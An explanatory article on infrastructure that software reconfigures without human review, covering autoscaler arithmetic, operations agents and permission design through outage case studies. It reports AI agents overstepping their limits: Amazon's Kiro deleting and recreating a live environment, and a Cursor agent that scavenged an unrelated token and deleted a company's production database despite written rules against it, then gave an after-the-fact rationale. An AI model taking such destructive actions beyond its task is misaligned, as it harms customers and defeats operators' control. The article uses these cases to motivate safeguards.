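# Infrastructure that reconfigures itself without human review: how it fails and how to keep it reliable

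## What these systems are and how they decide

Self-reconfiguring infrastructure is computing infrastructure (servers, networks, databases and the settings that connect them) that software changes while it runs, without a person approving each change. Most large online services rely on some of it. When traffic rises in the evening, a program adds servers. When a database machine fails, another program moves its work to a standby copy. More recently, cloud providers have begun to sell language-model agents that diagnose faults and, if the customer allows it, repair them. People still set the goals and limits, but there is no human review, meaning a person's approval of a specific change before it takes effect.

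### The control loop

Paul Horn, then IBM's senior vice president of research, gave the idea a name in March 2001: autonomic computing. He borrowed it from the autonomic nervous system, which, as Huebscher and McCann explain in their survey of the field, adjusts things like pupil size and digestion without our attention. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, then set out a structure that engineers still use. They divide a self-managing system into a managed element, such as a server or a database, and an autonomic manager, a program that watches the element and changes it. The manager repeats four steps:

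- Monitor: collect measurements from the element and its surroundings.
- Analyse: compare them with the goal and work out whether something is wrong.
- Plan: choose a change.
- Execute: apply it, then go back to monitoring.

All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the system. The cycle is called a control loop, and a program that runs one is called a controller. Administrators set the goal, and the controller chooses how to reach it.

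Because a controller runs repeatedly, it can correct its own errors. If it adds too few servers, it measures the shortfall on its next pass and adds more. Repetition is dangerous when the measurement is faulty, because the controller then makes the same mistake on every pass, faster than a person could enter the commands by hand.

### From a measurement to a new server

The most familiar controller is the autoscaler, which adds or removes servers or software instances as a measurement rises or falls. Kubernetes, the open-source system that many companies use to run software across large numbers of machines, includes one called the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler. Suppose an online shop runs ten copies of its checkout program and sets the autoscaler to keep average processor use at 60 per cent. If a sale pushes the average to 90 per cent, the autoscaler adds copies to bring it back down.

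By default the autoscaler reads that average every 15 seconds. It compares 90 with the target of 60, finds the gap large enough to act on, and computes how many copies would bring the average back to the target (here fifteen, by proportion). It checks fifteen against the maximum that the shop's engineers have set. Then it writes 15 into the checkout program's record, but it does not start any copies itself.

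Another controller compares the record with what is running, finds five copies missing and creates entries for them. A scheduler then assigns each new copy to a machine with room. If only three fit, a separate program, the cluster autoscaler, detects the two waiting copies and orders another virtual machine from the cloud provider. The machine boots, joins the cluster, downloads the checkout program and starts it. Once the new copies pass a health check, they begin to receive customers' requests. The decision took a fraction of a second, but getting the new server ready typically takes minutes.

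The server rental resulted from several control loops, each reacting to what another had written, and no single program in that chain decided on it. Kephart and Chess predicted that self-management would arise at least as much from interactions among elements as from the workings of any one element.

All of these programs belong to the control plane, the part of an infrastructure that decides and distributes configuration. The checkout copies, which answer customers, are outside it. If the control plane stops, running copies can keep serving customers for a while, but nothing can add or replace them. A control plane that is working correctly can still distribute a wrong setting, and every copy may receive it.

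### Operations agents

An operations agent uses a language model and tools to diagnose and change running infrastructure. When an alert arrives, the model reads logs and measurements, forms a hypothesis about the cause, writes a command, and reads the output to see what happened.

Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, point out that every way of managing a cloud, from web portal to command line, ends in calls to the provider's programming interface that read, create, update or destroy resources. An agent makes the same calls as an engineer or an autoscaler. An autoscaler's plan is a single number that a formula produces, between a minimum and a maximum, whereas an agent's plan can be any command that its permissions allow. Microsoft says that for its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, this can include anything a person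 could run from the Azure command line.

Yang and colleagues built four prototype agents on GPT-4-generation models and tested them on virtual-machine tasks, with eight differently worded trials per task. The command-line agent succeeded in every trial at creating machines, taking 1.6 steps on average. No agent succeeded more than 67 per cent of the time at updating existing machines. One update, switching a machine to a cheaper interruptible type, required saving its image, destroying it and building a new one, and three of the four agents failed to save the image. Models have improved enormously since, so these percentages are out of date. The gap between creating and updating will probably last longer, because creating something requires little knowledge of the current state, while reconfiguring it depends on that knowledge.

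### Three degrees of self-change

Systems of this kind differ in how deep their changes go.

The shallowest kind of change adjusts a quantity within a fixed design, and it is the only kind the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler makes. The autoscaler might increase the number of copies of the checkout program from ten to fifteen, but it doesn't change the program, the program's connections or the autoscaler's own rule. An engineer can list the possible outcomes in advance because the number of copies stays between a set minimum and maximum.

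A deeper change rewrites configuration or topology, meaning which parts exist and how they connect. AWS DevOps Agent, Amazon's operations agent, can do this. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) broke a demonstration application's connection through a network gateway and let the agent investigate. The agent proposed a new network route, Takayama approved it, and the application recovered. Failover systems make comparable changes without anyone present. Nobody can list all the configurations such a system might produce, but each change is visible when it happens, as a difference between the old settings and the new.

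The deepest kind of change is self-modification, where the system changes its own rules, memory or code. Kephart and Chess imagined a system that would install its own upgrades, test them and revert on error. Present-day agents modify themselves less dramatically, through memory. Microsoft describes Azure SRE Agent as weighing past incidents stored in its memory, so the same symptom might lead to a restart one time and added capacity another. AWS advertises that its agent continuously learns the customer's environment. Some agents go further and rewrite their own procedures. A new memory affects the infrastructure only later, when it influences some other decision, which makes it the hardest of these changes to review.

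### Where the person stands

Besides how deep their changes go, these systems differ in how people oversee them. A person can approve each action, which stops a bad change only if the approver spots it. A person can set policy in advance, such as a maximum server count or a ban on deletions, which stops every change of the kinds they foresaw but no others. Or a person can audit changes afterwards, which is too late to prevent them but can lead to better policy.

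*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) arranges these roles into five generations of cloud network operations. The scheme is Malik's own and not an industry standard. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking organisation.

| Generation | Who or what decides | Who or what acts | Typical failure, according to Malik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Engineer | Engineer | Knowledge leaves with senior staff |
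| 2. Scripted | Engineer | Script | Thousands of scripts, many untested or without a clear owner |
| 3. Rule-based | Fixed rule | Software | Silent failure in cases no rule foresaw |
| 4. AI-assisted | Engineer, on the AI's advice | Engineer keeps control | Too many recommendations, so engineers ignore them |
| 5. Autonomous | AI agents within set limits | AI agents | Agents gradually act beyond their tested scope |

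In the autonomous generation of these systems, people shift to auditing and setting policy. Safety depends on limits on the system's authority and on the damage one action can do, along with automatic rollback.

Autonomy does not rise steadily across the numbered generations in the table. Rule-based software acts without approval, while the AI-assisted generation again requires a human approver. An ordinary autoscaler is therefore less supervised than a sophisticated agent in approval mode. One company can easily run both, so it makes more sense to classify each type of change by generation than to assign the whole organisation a single level.

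### Why approval of each change gave way

Kephart and Chess argued in 2003 that systems would soon become too complex for even the most skilled people to manage, and that nobody could respond in time to a rapid stream of conflicting demands. Their IBM colleagues Ganek and Corbi wrote the same year that these systems required a growing number of skilled professionals to install, tune and maintain them.

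Autoscalers can make too many changes for people to review each one. A control loop that runs every 15 seconds runs 5,760 times a day. At a company with a thousand such services, that comes to 5.76 million runs a day, and if only one in a thousand leads to a change, someone would have to approve four changes a minute, day and night.

The case for skipping human review is less clear-cut for repairs. Malik's network had over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day, or one every 29 seconds. If an engineer needed ten minutes to approve each repair, approvals would take 500 hours a day, or roughly 63 eight-hour shifts. A company of Microsoft's size could pay for that, but the delay would be harder to eliminate, because a service stays broken while the proposed fix waits for review.

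Malik reports large gains from dropping the wait. Over about 18 months, mean time to resolution fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes. The system resolved 96.6 per cent of "qualified" incidents without human intervention, and no autonomous action caused an incident in the two most severe classes. These figures come from an insider and have not been independently checked. The comparison also favours the new system, because the 10.2 hours covered common incident types in general, while the 5 minutes covered only incidents that the agents resolved on their own. Malik advises starting with frequent, simple incidents, so some of the 122-fold improvement may come from which incidents qualified. Even a much smaller gain, though, would give an operations team a strong reason to adopt such a system.

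Human review can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it, because an approval given without thought is worth very little. AWS says that AI coding tools have increased the number of proposed code changes beyond what reviewers can handle, and that teams under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. AWS was announcing an automated reviewer at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

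### What runs in production in late 2026

Conventional controllers are long established. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) mapped 1,794 studies and found production deployments of predictive autoscaling, which adds capacity ahead of expected load, but it lists dependable operation by AI agents among the main gaps. A language model did much of the screening from titles and abstracts, so the map is rough, though it fits what the vendors' own settings suggest.

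Microsoft has moved furthest towards unattended action. In July 2025, its Azure SRE Agent needed the customer's approval for every action. By June 2026, Microsoft offered two main modes. In Review, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. A new agent starts in Review, but that setting is only a fallback. Every incident response plan and scheduled task has its own setting, which starts in Autonomous.

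Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching particular triggers to Autonomous. The default is Autonomous, so a customer who doesn't change it on a production response plan is going against Microsoft's advice. Anyone responsible for such an agent should check the setting on each plan.

In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails and Teams messages and query outside data sources without approval, and presumably it can change its own memory without approval too, since that is not an infrastructure operation. Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains that the mode determines whether the agent asks first, while permissions determine what it can access. Even in Autonomous mode, an agent that lacks a permission has to request temporary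 access.

AWS DevOps Agent can investigate on its own, but a person still has to approve its repairs, even though AWS markets it as an "autonomous on-call engineer". During the preview, AWS advised customers to grant the agent read-only permissions. AWS made the product generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026) and gave it the ability to change resources on 25 August. According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, an operator must approve every such change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that one operation. AWS also limits the agent to a list of supported operations. In Takayama's test, it could not repair a firewall rule because that operation was not on the list. The agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves.

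That may change with AWS Ops Agent, a successor that AWS announced as generally available in December 2026. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), a machine-generated news item, says the agent can review changes before production and help resolve problems, but does not describe any approval settings.

The more often the agent is wrong, the more the approval step matters. InfoQ (2026) reported that DevOps Agent found root causes with 94 per cent accuracy in preview. If that held in general, about one diagnosis in seventeen would be wrong. A wrong diagnosis takes up some of an attentive approver's time, but in an unattended system it can lead to a change in production.

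AWS cites an IDC survey of July 2026 in which 95 per cent of enterprises ran at least one agent-enabled workflow in production, but the survey counts agents of every kind, including those that never touch infrastructure. Malik cites a 2024 Gartner report that puts the share of enterprises with meaningful autonomous operations below 15 per cent, but it predates the products described here. Individual cases are more informative. The number of incident types handled autonomously on Malik's network rose from 12 to 47 in six months, and AWS presents Nubank, a bank with more than 140 million customers, as having automated its disaster recovery with DevOps Agent.

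## Setting what the system may change on its own

An agent with permission to add a server may also have permission to delete a database. Choosing one mode for the whole agent, such as Microsoft's Review or Autonomous, applies the same rule to both actions. It is safer to decide for each action whether it needs human approval, before the system runs unattended.

### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

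Begin by listing every operation that the system's credentials allow. The list is usually much longer than anyone expects the system to need. For each operation, answer four questions:

- Reversibility: what would undo it, how long would that take, and what would still be missing afterwards?
- Blast radius, meaning how much of the system one wrong change can damage: what stops working if the change hits the wrong object?
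- Speed of effect: how soon does the harm begin, and could anyone step in first?
- Ease of detection: how soon would an alarm go off, and would it point to this change?

The answers depend on the object as well as the operation. The same command can delete a test database or the customers' database, depending on the name it is given. The team should therefore rate the action by the worst object the credentials can reach, even if the system is supposed to choose another. If the answer is alarming, the team should split the action in two and permit only the harmless half.

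Multiplying the share of the service affected by the total time taken to notice and undo the problem gives a rough estimate of the damage. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, describes two examples in its availability report for May. On 6 May, a configuration change removed the network path to the service behind its coding agent's sessions, and every request failed for 11 minutes until engineers reverted the change. On 15 May, a planned failover sent traffic for GitHub Actions, the service that runs customers' tests and software releases, to the wrong place. At the peak, 42 per cent of runs failed, and engineers took 29 minutes to correct the routing, which is equivalent to at most about 12 minutes of full outage. The failover affected a smaller share of its service but did about as much damage, because the repair took longer.

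How quickly a change takes effect matters because a slow change leaves time to intervene. On 4 May, GitHub was changing the structure of a large database table while the site ran. The work went smoothly for several hours, until traffic rose towards the weekly peak and the database ran out of connections. Engineers noticed within about three minutes of the first errors, but a monitor tracking the growing pressure on the database could have paused the work earlier.

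An action can run unattended if someone has tested a way to undo it and the estimated worst-case damage is tolerable. If the undo works but the estimated damage is too high, operators should limit the action, for example by capping how many servers it can touch at once. If there is no way to undo the action, they should build one or not let the action run unattended.

The table applies these questions to a typical online service. The limits are starting points, and a particular system may need stricter ones.

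| Action | Undo | Blast radius | Speed | Detection | Starting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server | Easy, within minutes | Small, unless many additions exhaust a shared limit | Minutes | Easy | Unattended, up to a maximum number and rate |
| Remove a server | A replacement takes minutes, and data on the old disk may be gone | Grows with each removal | Seconds | Easy under load, hard at quiet times | Unattended, above a minimum number |
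| Change a DNS record, which turns a name into a network address | Easy to correct, but other computers may keep the wrong address for hours | Everything behind the name | Seconds to hours | Uneven, because only some users have trouble at first | Unattended between addresses that engineers have tested |
| Change a network route | Fast, if engineers can still get in | Everything behind the route | Seconds | Easy if traffic stops, hard if the change exposes something | Unattended for tested changes that revert automatically |
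| Switch to a standby database | Difficult if the standby lacks recent data | Every program that uses the database | Seconds to minutes | Easy for an outage, hard for missing data | Unattended if the standby is up to date |
| Change a database's structure | Slow | Every program that uses the table | Minutes to hours | Hard until traffic rises | A person starts it, and software pauses it under load |
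| Suspend an account | Easy for the account, slower for side effects | One user, or every customer if the account belongs to a shared service | Seconds | Hard to trace | Unattended, except for protected accounts |
| Delete a database | Impossible without delayed deletion or a separate backup | Every program that uses the database | Seconds | Easy, but too late | No permission for the agent, and delayed deletion for everyone |

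Even adding servers needs a limit. On 5 May, a routine expansion at GitHub created virtual machines so quickly that it hit an internal cap on fetching their disk images. The software should have slowed down, but it did not recognise the error code. About 13.5 per cent of jobs that requested a standard machine failed. The repair introduced unexpected configuration data that blocked new machines the next morning, and 17.1 per cent of jobs on standard Ubuntu machines failed.

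### Permissions borrowed from an engineer

Many agents run with the permissions of whoever starts them. This is convenient, but it lets the agent change anything that person might need to change. An AWS outage in mid-December 2025 involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, running with its user's permissions.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool, change a system that customers used. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although Kiro normally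 requires sign-off from two people, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026).

Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows AWS customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had inquired about it. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

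Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that "one of 39 regions" understated the event. He wrote that Cost Explorer went down for AWS's whole mainland China partition, a separate division of its cloud, but AWS told The Decoder that the outage was in one of its two regions there.

The newspaper's sources described a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that this outage affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in the company.

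The two accounts of the December outage largely agree about what happened and differ mostly about blame. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not deny it, and the newspaper's sources also described an agent with an operator's full permissions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment. But few engineers would rebuild a live system if a smaller change would do, and a company can come to rely on that restraint without noticing. Once an agent has the role, its permissions have to prevent the changes that an engineer's judgement used to prevent.

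Deleting the environment was harder to undo than it seemed. If the Financial Times' sources are right, recreating it took 13 hours. A role that allowed Kiro to modify the production environment but not delete it would have prevented the outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which helps only when reviewers catch mistakes.

A ban on deletion also has to cover deletions that look like updates. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, switching to a cheaper interruptible machine required destroying the old one. The agent that used Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from a written description, only had to edit one attribute, and Terraform destroyed the machine. Someone reading that edit could easily miss the deletion. The cloud provider's interface still receives a request to delete the machine, so the ban should be enforced there.

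### Why a written rule does not bind an agent

Operators often give an agent written instructions about what it must not do. These instructions make a forbidden command less likely because the language model reads them when generating its next step, but nothing checks the command against them. The infrastructure does enforce permissions, by checking the agent's credential and refusing any operation it does not allow, whatever the model has generated.

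Suppose an agent handles 200 tasks a day, and in one task out of a thousand, deleting something looks like an attractive shortcut. That happens 73 times a year. If a written rule prevents 95 per cent of those deletions, the agent still makes three or four of them each year. If its credential doesn't allow it to delete anything, all 73 attempts fail.

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted production data at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

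To do so, the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage domain names, unaware that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too. The most recent copy stored elsewhere was three months old.

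The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. He had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered.

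Railway could recover the data because it kept separate disaster backups offsite. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that restoring the data took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in direct contact with Crane. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer got all its data back. PocketOS suffered a long interruption but apparently no permanent loss. Most of the delay came before the restoration began, so an estimate of undo time should include the time needed to find someone who knows how to reverse the change.

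Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both warned against destructive actions. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This account is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can give a plausible explanation that isn't the real cause. The rule it quoted also named git commands, which manage versions of code, and did not mention disks. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing," which holds whatever the agent's real reason was.

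The misjudged property was blast radius, since a command meant for staging reached production. A token that could only change domain names would have stopped the command.

### Narrow credentials

This remedy is usually called least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. A credential can be limited by where it works, which operations it allows and how long it lasts.

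Crane complained that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab disagreed, saying that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right, because the narrower tokens limited where a token worked, while Crane also wanted to limit what it could do there. A token for managing production domain names needs access to production, so restricting it to that environment might still have left it able to delete the production disk.

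Credentials that expire quickly reduce the risk from forgotten ones. The PocketOS token was still valid when the agent found it in an old file. If it had expired an hour after Crane used it, it would have been useless to the agent. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. AWS DevOps Agent goes further by using temporary credentials for each approved operation.

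### Reading and writing as separate jobs

An agent has to look at a great deal of a system to diagnose a fault, but usually needs to change very little to repair it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, built an operations system around this difference. They divided the work among four agents:

- The Observer forms hypotheses and decides what to do next, but cannot run commands.
- The Probe runs commands that only read, such as listing programs or fetching logs.
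- The Executor can change the system, but only with commands that match one of 47 approved patterns. It can ask for a check by the Probe first, and the system logs everything it does.
- The Compressor condenses the output of the Probe and Executor into a summary, which is all the Observer receives.

If the Observer wrongly flags a database for deletion, it can only pass an instruction to the Executor, whose filter rejects any command that isn't on the allowlist.

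The team tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 tasks that involve faults in live Kubernetes clusters. Using the small open model Qwen3-14B, AOI solved 66.3 per cent of the tasks in at least one of five attempts. STRATUS, an earlier multi-agent system, solved 41.9 per cent with the same model. The average success rate per attempt, which is closer to what an operator would experience, was 38.6 per cent for AOI and 22.1 per cent for STRATUS. On tasks that required a repair, AOI averaged only 23.1 per cent.

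The paper credits the separation for much of the gain, arguing that it stops agents from attempting repairs before they finish the diagnosis. That is plausible, but AOI also handles memory and long outputs differently from STRATUS, and the comparison does not isolate any one feature's effect. The comparison does suggest that an agent can lose direct write access without getting worse at diagnosis. The benchmark scored solved tasks, so it gives little evidence of how much damage the filter would prevent in production.

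In this design, an approved command can still be destructive if it contains the wrong number. One of the benchmark's faults sets a program's number of copies to zero, so a filter that allows scaling also needs to enforce a minimum. An agent with read-only access can also gain the ability to make changes if it finds a password or token. The PocketOS agent was able to delete because it found a credential in a file it could read, so a diagnostic agent's read permission should exclude places where credentials are stored.

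### Delayed deletion

Some programs need to delete things. For them, the platform can mark an object as deleted, hide it, and destroy the data only after a waiting period. A deletion can be undone during that period, so nobody has to predict which deletions will be mistakes.

Railway already had such a delay when PocketOS lost its database, but only for deletions made through the dashboard, which could be undone for 48 hours. The same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a Railway user ran into this gap on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Two volumes were in conflict, and the user deleted the wrong one through the programming interface. Railway's staff replied that the deletion was permanent and that the interface bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The post does not mention an AI agent, so a careful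 rating of this operation would have revealed the danger before any agent was involved.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including the backups. A person also needs to be notified of the deletion, or nobody may look until the delay has expired. Railway already emailed a restoration link for deletions made through its dashboard. The delay should be longer than the longest time a loss could go unnoticed. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday evening. A company whose staff return on Monday morning would need at least three days, and more for data that it uses only at the end of the month. The agent's credential must not be able to shorten the delay or permanently delete the data before it ends.

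Railway also offers a different kind of staging, in which the platform collects proposed changes and applies none of them until the user presses deploy. In May 2026, the user danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent said it had erased a disk. Railway's automated support replied that the change had only been staged and then discarded. Another user, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the same agent had actually deleted a database and its disk. Nobody from Railway confirmed or disputed this in the thread, but the report is reason enough to test a staging feature on a disposable database before relying on it.

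### Lists of protected objects

Some actions, such as suspending accounts, are worth automating for almost every object but disastrous to automate for a few. A large website gets far more spam and abuse than its staff could review by hand, and a wrong suspension normally locks out a single user.

On 26 May 2026, GitHub's automated account review wrongly suspended a service account that GitHub Actions used to prove its identity when starting customers' jobs and downloading the components they needed. From 10:40 to 12:16 UTC, every newly queued run failed to start. GitHub then restored the account and, four minutes later, exempted it from automated review.

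After the account was restored, runs that had to download components kept failing until 12:56, because another service had stored the account's suspended status and engineers had to redeploy that service. The suspension had also hidden a small number of issues, comments and other posts, which GitHub later restored. In total, the incident caused 96 minutes of full outage for new runs and 40 minutes of partial failure.

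The review system misjudged the blast radius of the suspension, treating an account that every Actions customer depended on like any other. A protected-object list would have stopped the suspension, and GitHub has since created one that names all the service accounts automated systems cannot suspend. GitHub says it is making sure that every account-management tool enforces the list, because a list inside the review system alone would not stop the next tool that gains the power to suspend accounts.

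Operators can find candidates for such a list by asking what would stop working if each object vanished. Service accounts, backups, the main DNS records and engineers' emergency accounts usually belong on it. A list maintained by hand will eventually miss something, such as a service account that a team creates next month. Protecting objects by type is more reliable, because every new service account is then exempt as soon as it is created. The system must not be able to edit the list, since an agent that can remove an entry can then delete the object that entry protected.

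## Choosing what the system measures and how strongly it reacts

Permissions limit what a controller can do. Within those limits, a measurement and a short formula usually determine its behaviour. If the measurement is misleading, the controller can do a lot of harm while staying within its permissions.

### The arithmetic of an autoscaler

Kubernetes' Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, which took the online shop's checkout program from ten copies to fifteen, uses this rule:

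new count = current count × measured value ÷ target, rounded up

In an example from Kubernetes (2025), a web application has 50 copies that average 90 per cent processor use, against a target of 75 per cent. The rule gives 50 × 90 ÷ 75 = 60 copies.

The rule assumes that the total work stays the same and that new copies take an equal share of it. Fifty copies that are 90 per cent busy do as much work as 45 fully busy ones. If 60 copies share that work evenly, each is 75 per cent busy, which is the target. The autoscaler never checks either assumption, and fifteen seconds later it applies the rule again to whatever it measures then.

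Engineers can give the autoscaler several measurements. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it calculates a replica count from each one and adopts the largest. This protects customers from a shortage that only one measurement reveals, but one bad measurement can also keep the count high.

### Choosing a measurement the controller can move

A measurement is suitable only if the controller's own action moves it towards the target. If the controller adds servers when a measurement is too high, the added servers must lower it by roughly the proportion the formula assumes. AWS's *Target tracking scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* (2025) sets the same condition and lists three popular measurements that fail it.

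The total number of incoming requests is a poor measure for scaling because it doesn't fall when the system adds servers. Suppose the target is 1,000 requests a minute, ten servers receive 1,200, and the system multiplies the number of servers by the ratio of requests to target, rounding up. It increases the servers to 12, but customers still send 1,200 requests a minute, so it goes on to 15, 18, 22 and 27 until it reaches the maximum. Measuring requests per server fixes this. If the target is 100 per server and ten servers receive 120 each, the system increases the servers to 12 and the load on each drops to 100.

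Queue length fails for a similar reason, and AWS suggests dividing it by the number of servers too. Response time fails differently, because it falls when servers are added but not in proportion to their number. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a server that needs 50 milliseconds of work per request answers in 100 milliseconds when it is half busy and in 500 when it is 90 per cent busy. With ten servers at 90 per cent and a target of 100 milliseconds, the proportional rule would give 50 servers, although 18 would be enough.

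Engineers can test a measurement before they trust it. While traffic is steady, they raise the number of instances by hand from ten to twelve. A usable measurement should fall by about a sixth. If it hardly changes, the autoscaler will not be able to change it by adding instances either.

### A target that more servers could not reach

Sentry makes software that tracks errors in other companies' programs. One of its internal services normally ran as about 32 copies, but in 2026 an engineer found that it had been running at its maximum of 256 for hours. The number of copies had risen eightfold, although outside traffic had only doubled. Sentry's *How one quadratic webhook handler pinned our autoscaler at its ceiling* describes the search for the cause, which took weeks.

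The autoscaler followed five measurements. Two of them drove most of the growth: requests per second and the 95th percentile of "busyness", which is the level that the busiest 5 per cent of servers reach or exceed. That percentile was regularly 100 per cent, even though average processor use was very low and responses were as fast as usual. The engineer raised the busyness target by 15 per cent, but the autoscaler kept adding copies.

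Adding copies to share the work lowers an average but may not lower a high percentile, because a few copies stuck on slow requests stay busy however many idle ones run beside them. Sentry's conclusion that such a target can never be satisfied is slightly too strong. If the 95th percentile is taken across copies, five busy copies would stop affecting it once there were 100 copies in total and the rest were nearly idle. But two busy copies out of 32 are enough to hold it at 100 per cent, as are 13 out of 256, so a modest number of slow requests can make the autoscaler keep adding copies until it reaches its maximum.

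The autoscaler's speed limits made this worse. It added four copies every 90 seconds, but it waited five minutes before removing any, and then removed two every 150 seconds.

- Climbing from 32 to 256 means adding 224 copies. That takes 56 additions, or 84 minutes.
- Returning to 32 takes 112 removals, or 280 minutes. With the initial wait, that comes to 4 hours and 45 minutes.

Even short bursts of traffic could therefore push the count up over time. Suppose a 15-minute burst arrives every hour and adds 40 copies. In the 45 minutes before the next burst, the autoscaler waits five minutes and then removes 32. The count rises by eight an hour, and the 24th burst takes it to 256.

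The engineer switched to the 75th percentile, raised the number of requests each copy was expected to handle, and doubled the rate at which copies were removed. The number of copies came down more often, but it still stayed near the maximum during the weekly peak, from Tuesday evening to Thursday afternoon.

The underlying cause was a real increase in work. Total calls to the service looked flat, but when engineers counted each type separately, they found that one fairly resource-intensive call had increased tenfold within a week. It came from Sentry's connection to GitLab, a code-hosting service. Because of a four-year-old bug, more than 2,000 customer installations had become attached to the same record. In mid-September, a fix to another feature switched on GitLab's automatic notifications for all of them. The work needed to handle each notification grew with the square of the number of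 installations. Two thousand squared is four million, which is consistent with Sentry's estimate that one notification could trigger millions of internal calls. After a colleague patched the code, the service returned almost to its normal size.

A better target would have saved Sentry money but left the bug in place, and the bug might have been harder to notice with fewer idle servers. An alarm on the number of copies per unit of outside traffic would have helped more. That ratio had quadrupled, which ordinary customer growth doesn't explain.

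### Measurements that miss the real limit

A measurement can pass the basic test and still describe the wrong part of the system. On 17 August 2026, traffic to GitHub reached a new peak, and one data centre's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, exceeded their limits. Many of GitHub's services run with a sidecar, a helper program that sits beside the main program and carries its network traffic. GitHub reports that a sidecar reached its concurrency limit, the most requests it can handle at once, and did not scale up. GitHub is correcting its autoscaling policies to account for the sidecar's capacity as well as the host service's, so the original policies evidently left out the sidecar.

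Requests backed up behind the sidecar, several load balancers ran out of network connections, and logins began to fail across many services. A bug that made clients retry too much slowed the recovery. The outage lasted 7 hours and 35 minutes according to GitHub's monthly report, and 7 hours and 47 minutes according to *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), by GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov. Fedorov blames a failure to scale critical components ahead of demand. Developers' monthly commits, or saved changes to code, had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April.

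The Kubernetes documentation warns of a blind spot of this kind. By default, the autoscaler adds up the processor use of all the programs in a copy. If the main program uses 1.2 of its three reserved cores and its sidecar uses all of its reserved half core, together they use 1.7 of 3.5 cores, or 49 per cent. With a target of 60 per cent, the autoscaler would remove copies even though the sidecar was at its limit.

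Kubernetes can track each program in the copy separately, which solves that example. It might not have solved GitHub's problem, because a sidecar can reach its maximum number of open requests while its processor is mostly idle. Operators therefore need to list every limit a request can hit, such as processor time, memory, open connections and requests in progress, then use load tests to find which limit is reached first and scale on that one. GitHub is now auditing these limits across the affected services.

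Measurements can also change their meaning during a fault. On 4 January 2021, part of AWS's network became overloaded and started losing traffic for Slack, the workplace messaging service. Slack was scaling its web servers based on processor use and the share of worker threads in use, with each thread handling one request at a time (Slack, 2021). As the network slowed, the threads spent more time waiting for answers from other machines. Waiting takes almost no processor time, so processor use fell and the autoscaler removed servers.

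With a target of 60 per cent, the formula would mistakenly cut 300 servers to 200 if the measured value dropped from 60 to 40 per cent while just as many people were trying to use the service. Slack's autoscaler also shut down machines while engineers were logged into them to investigate the problem.

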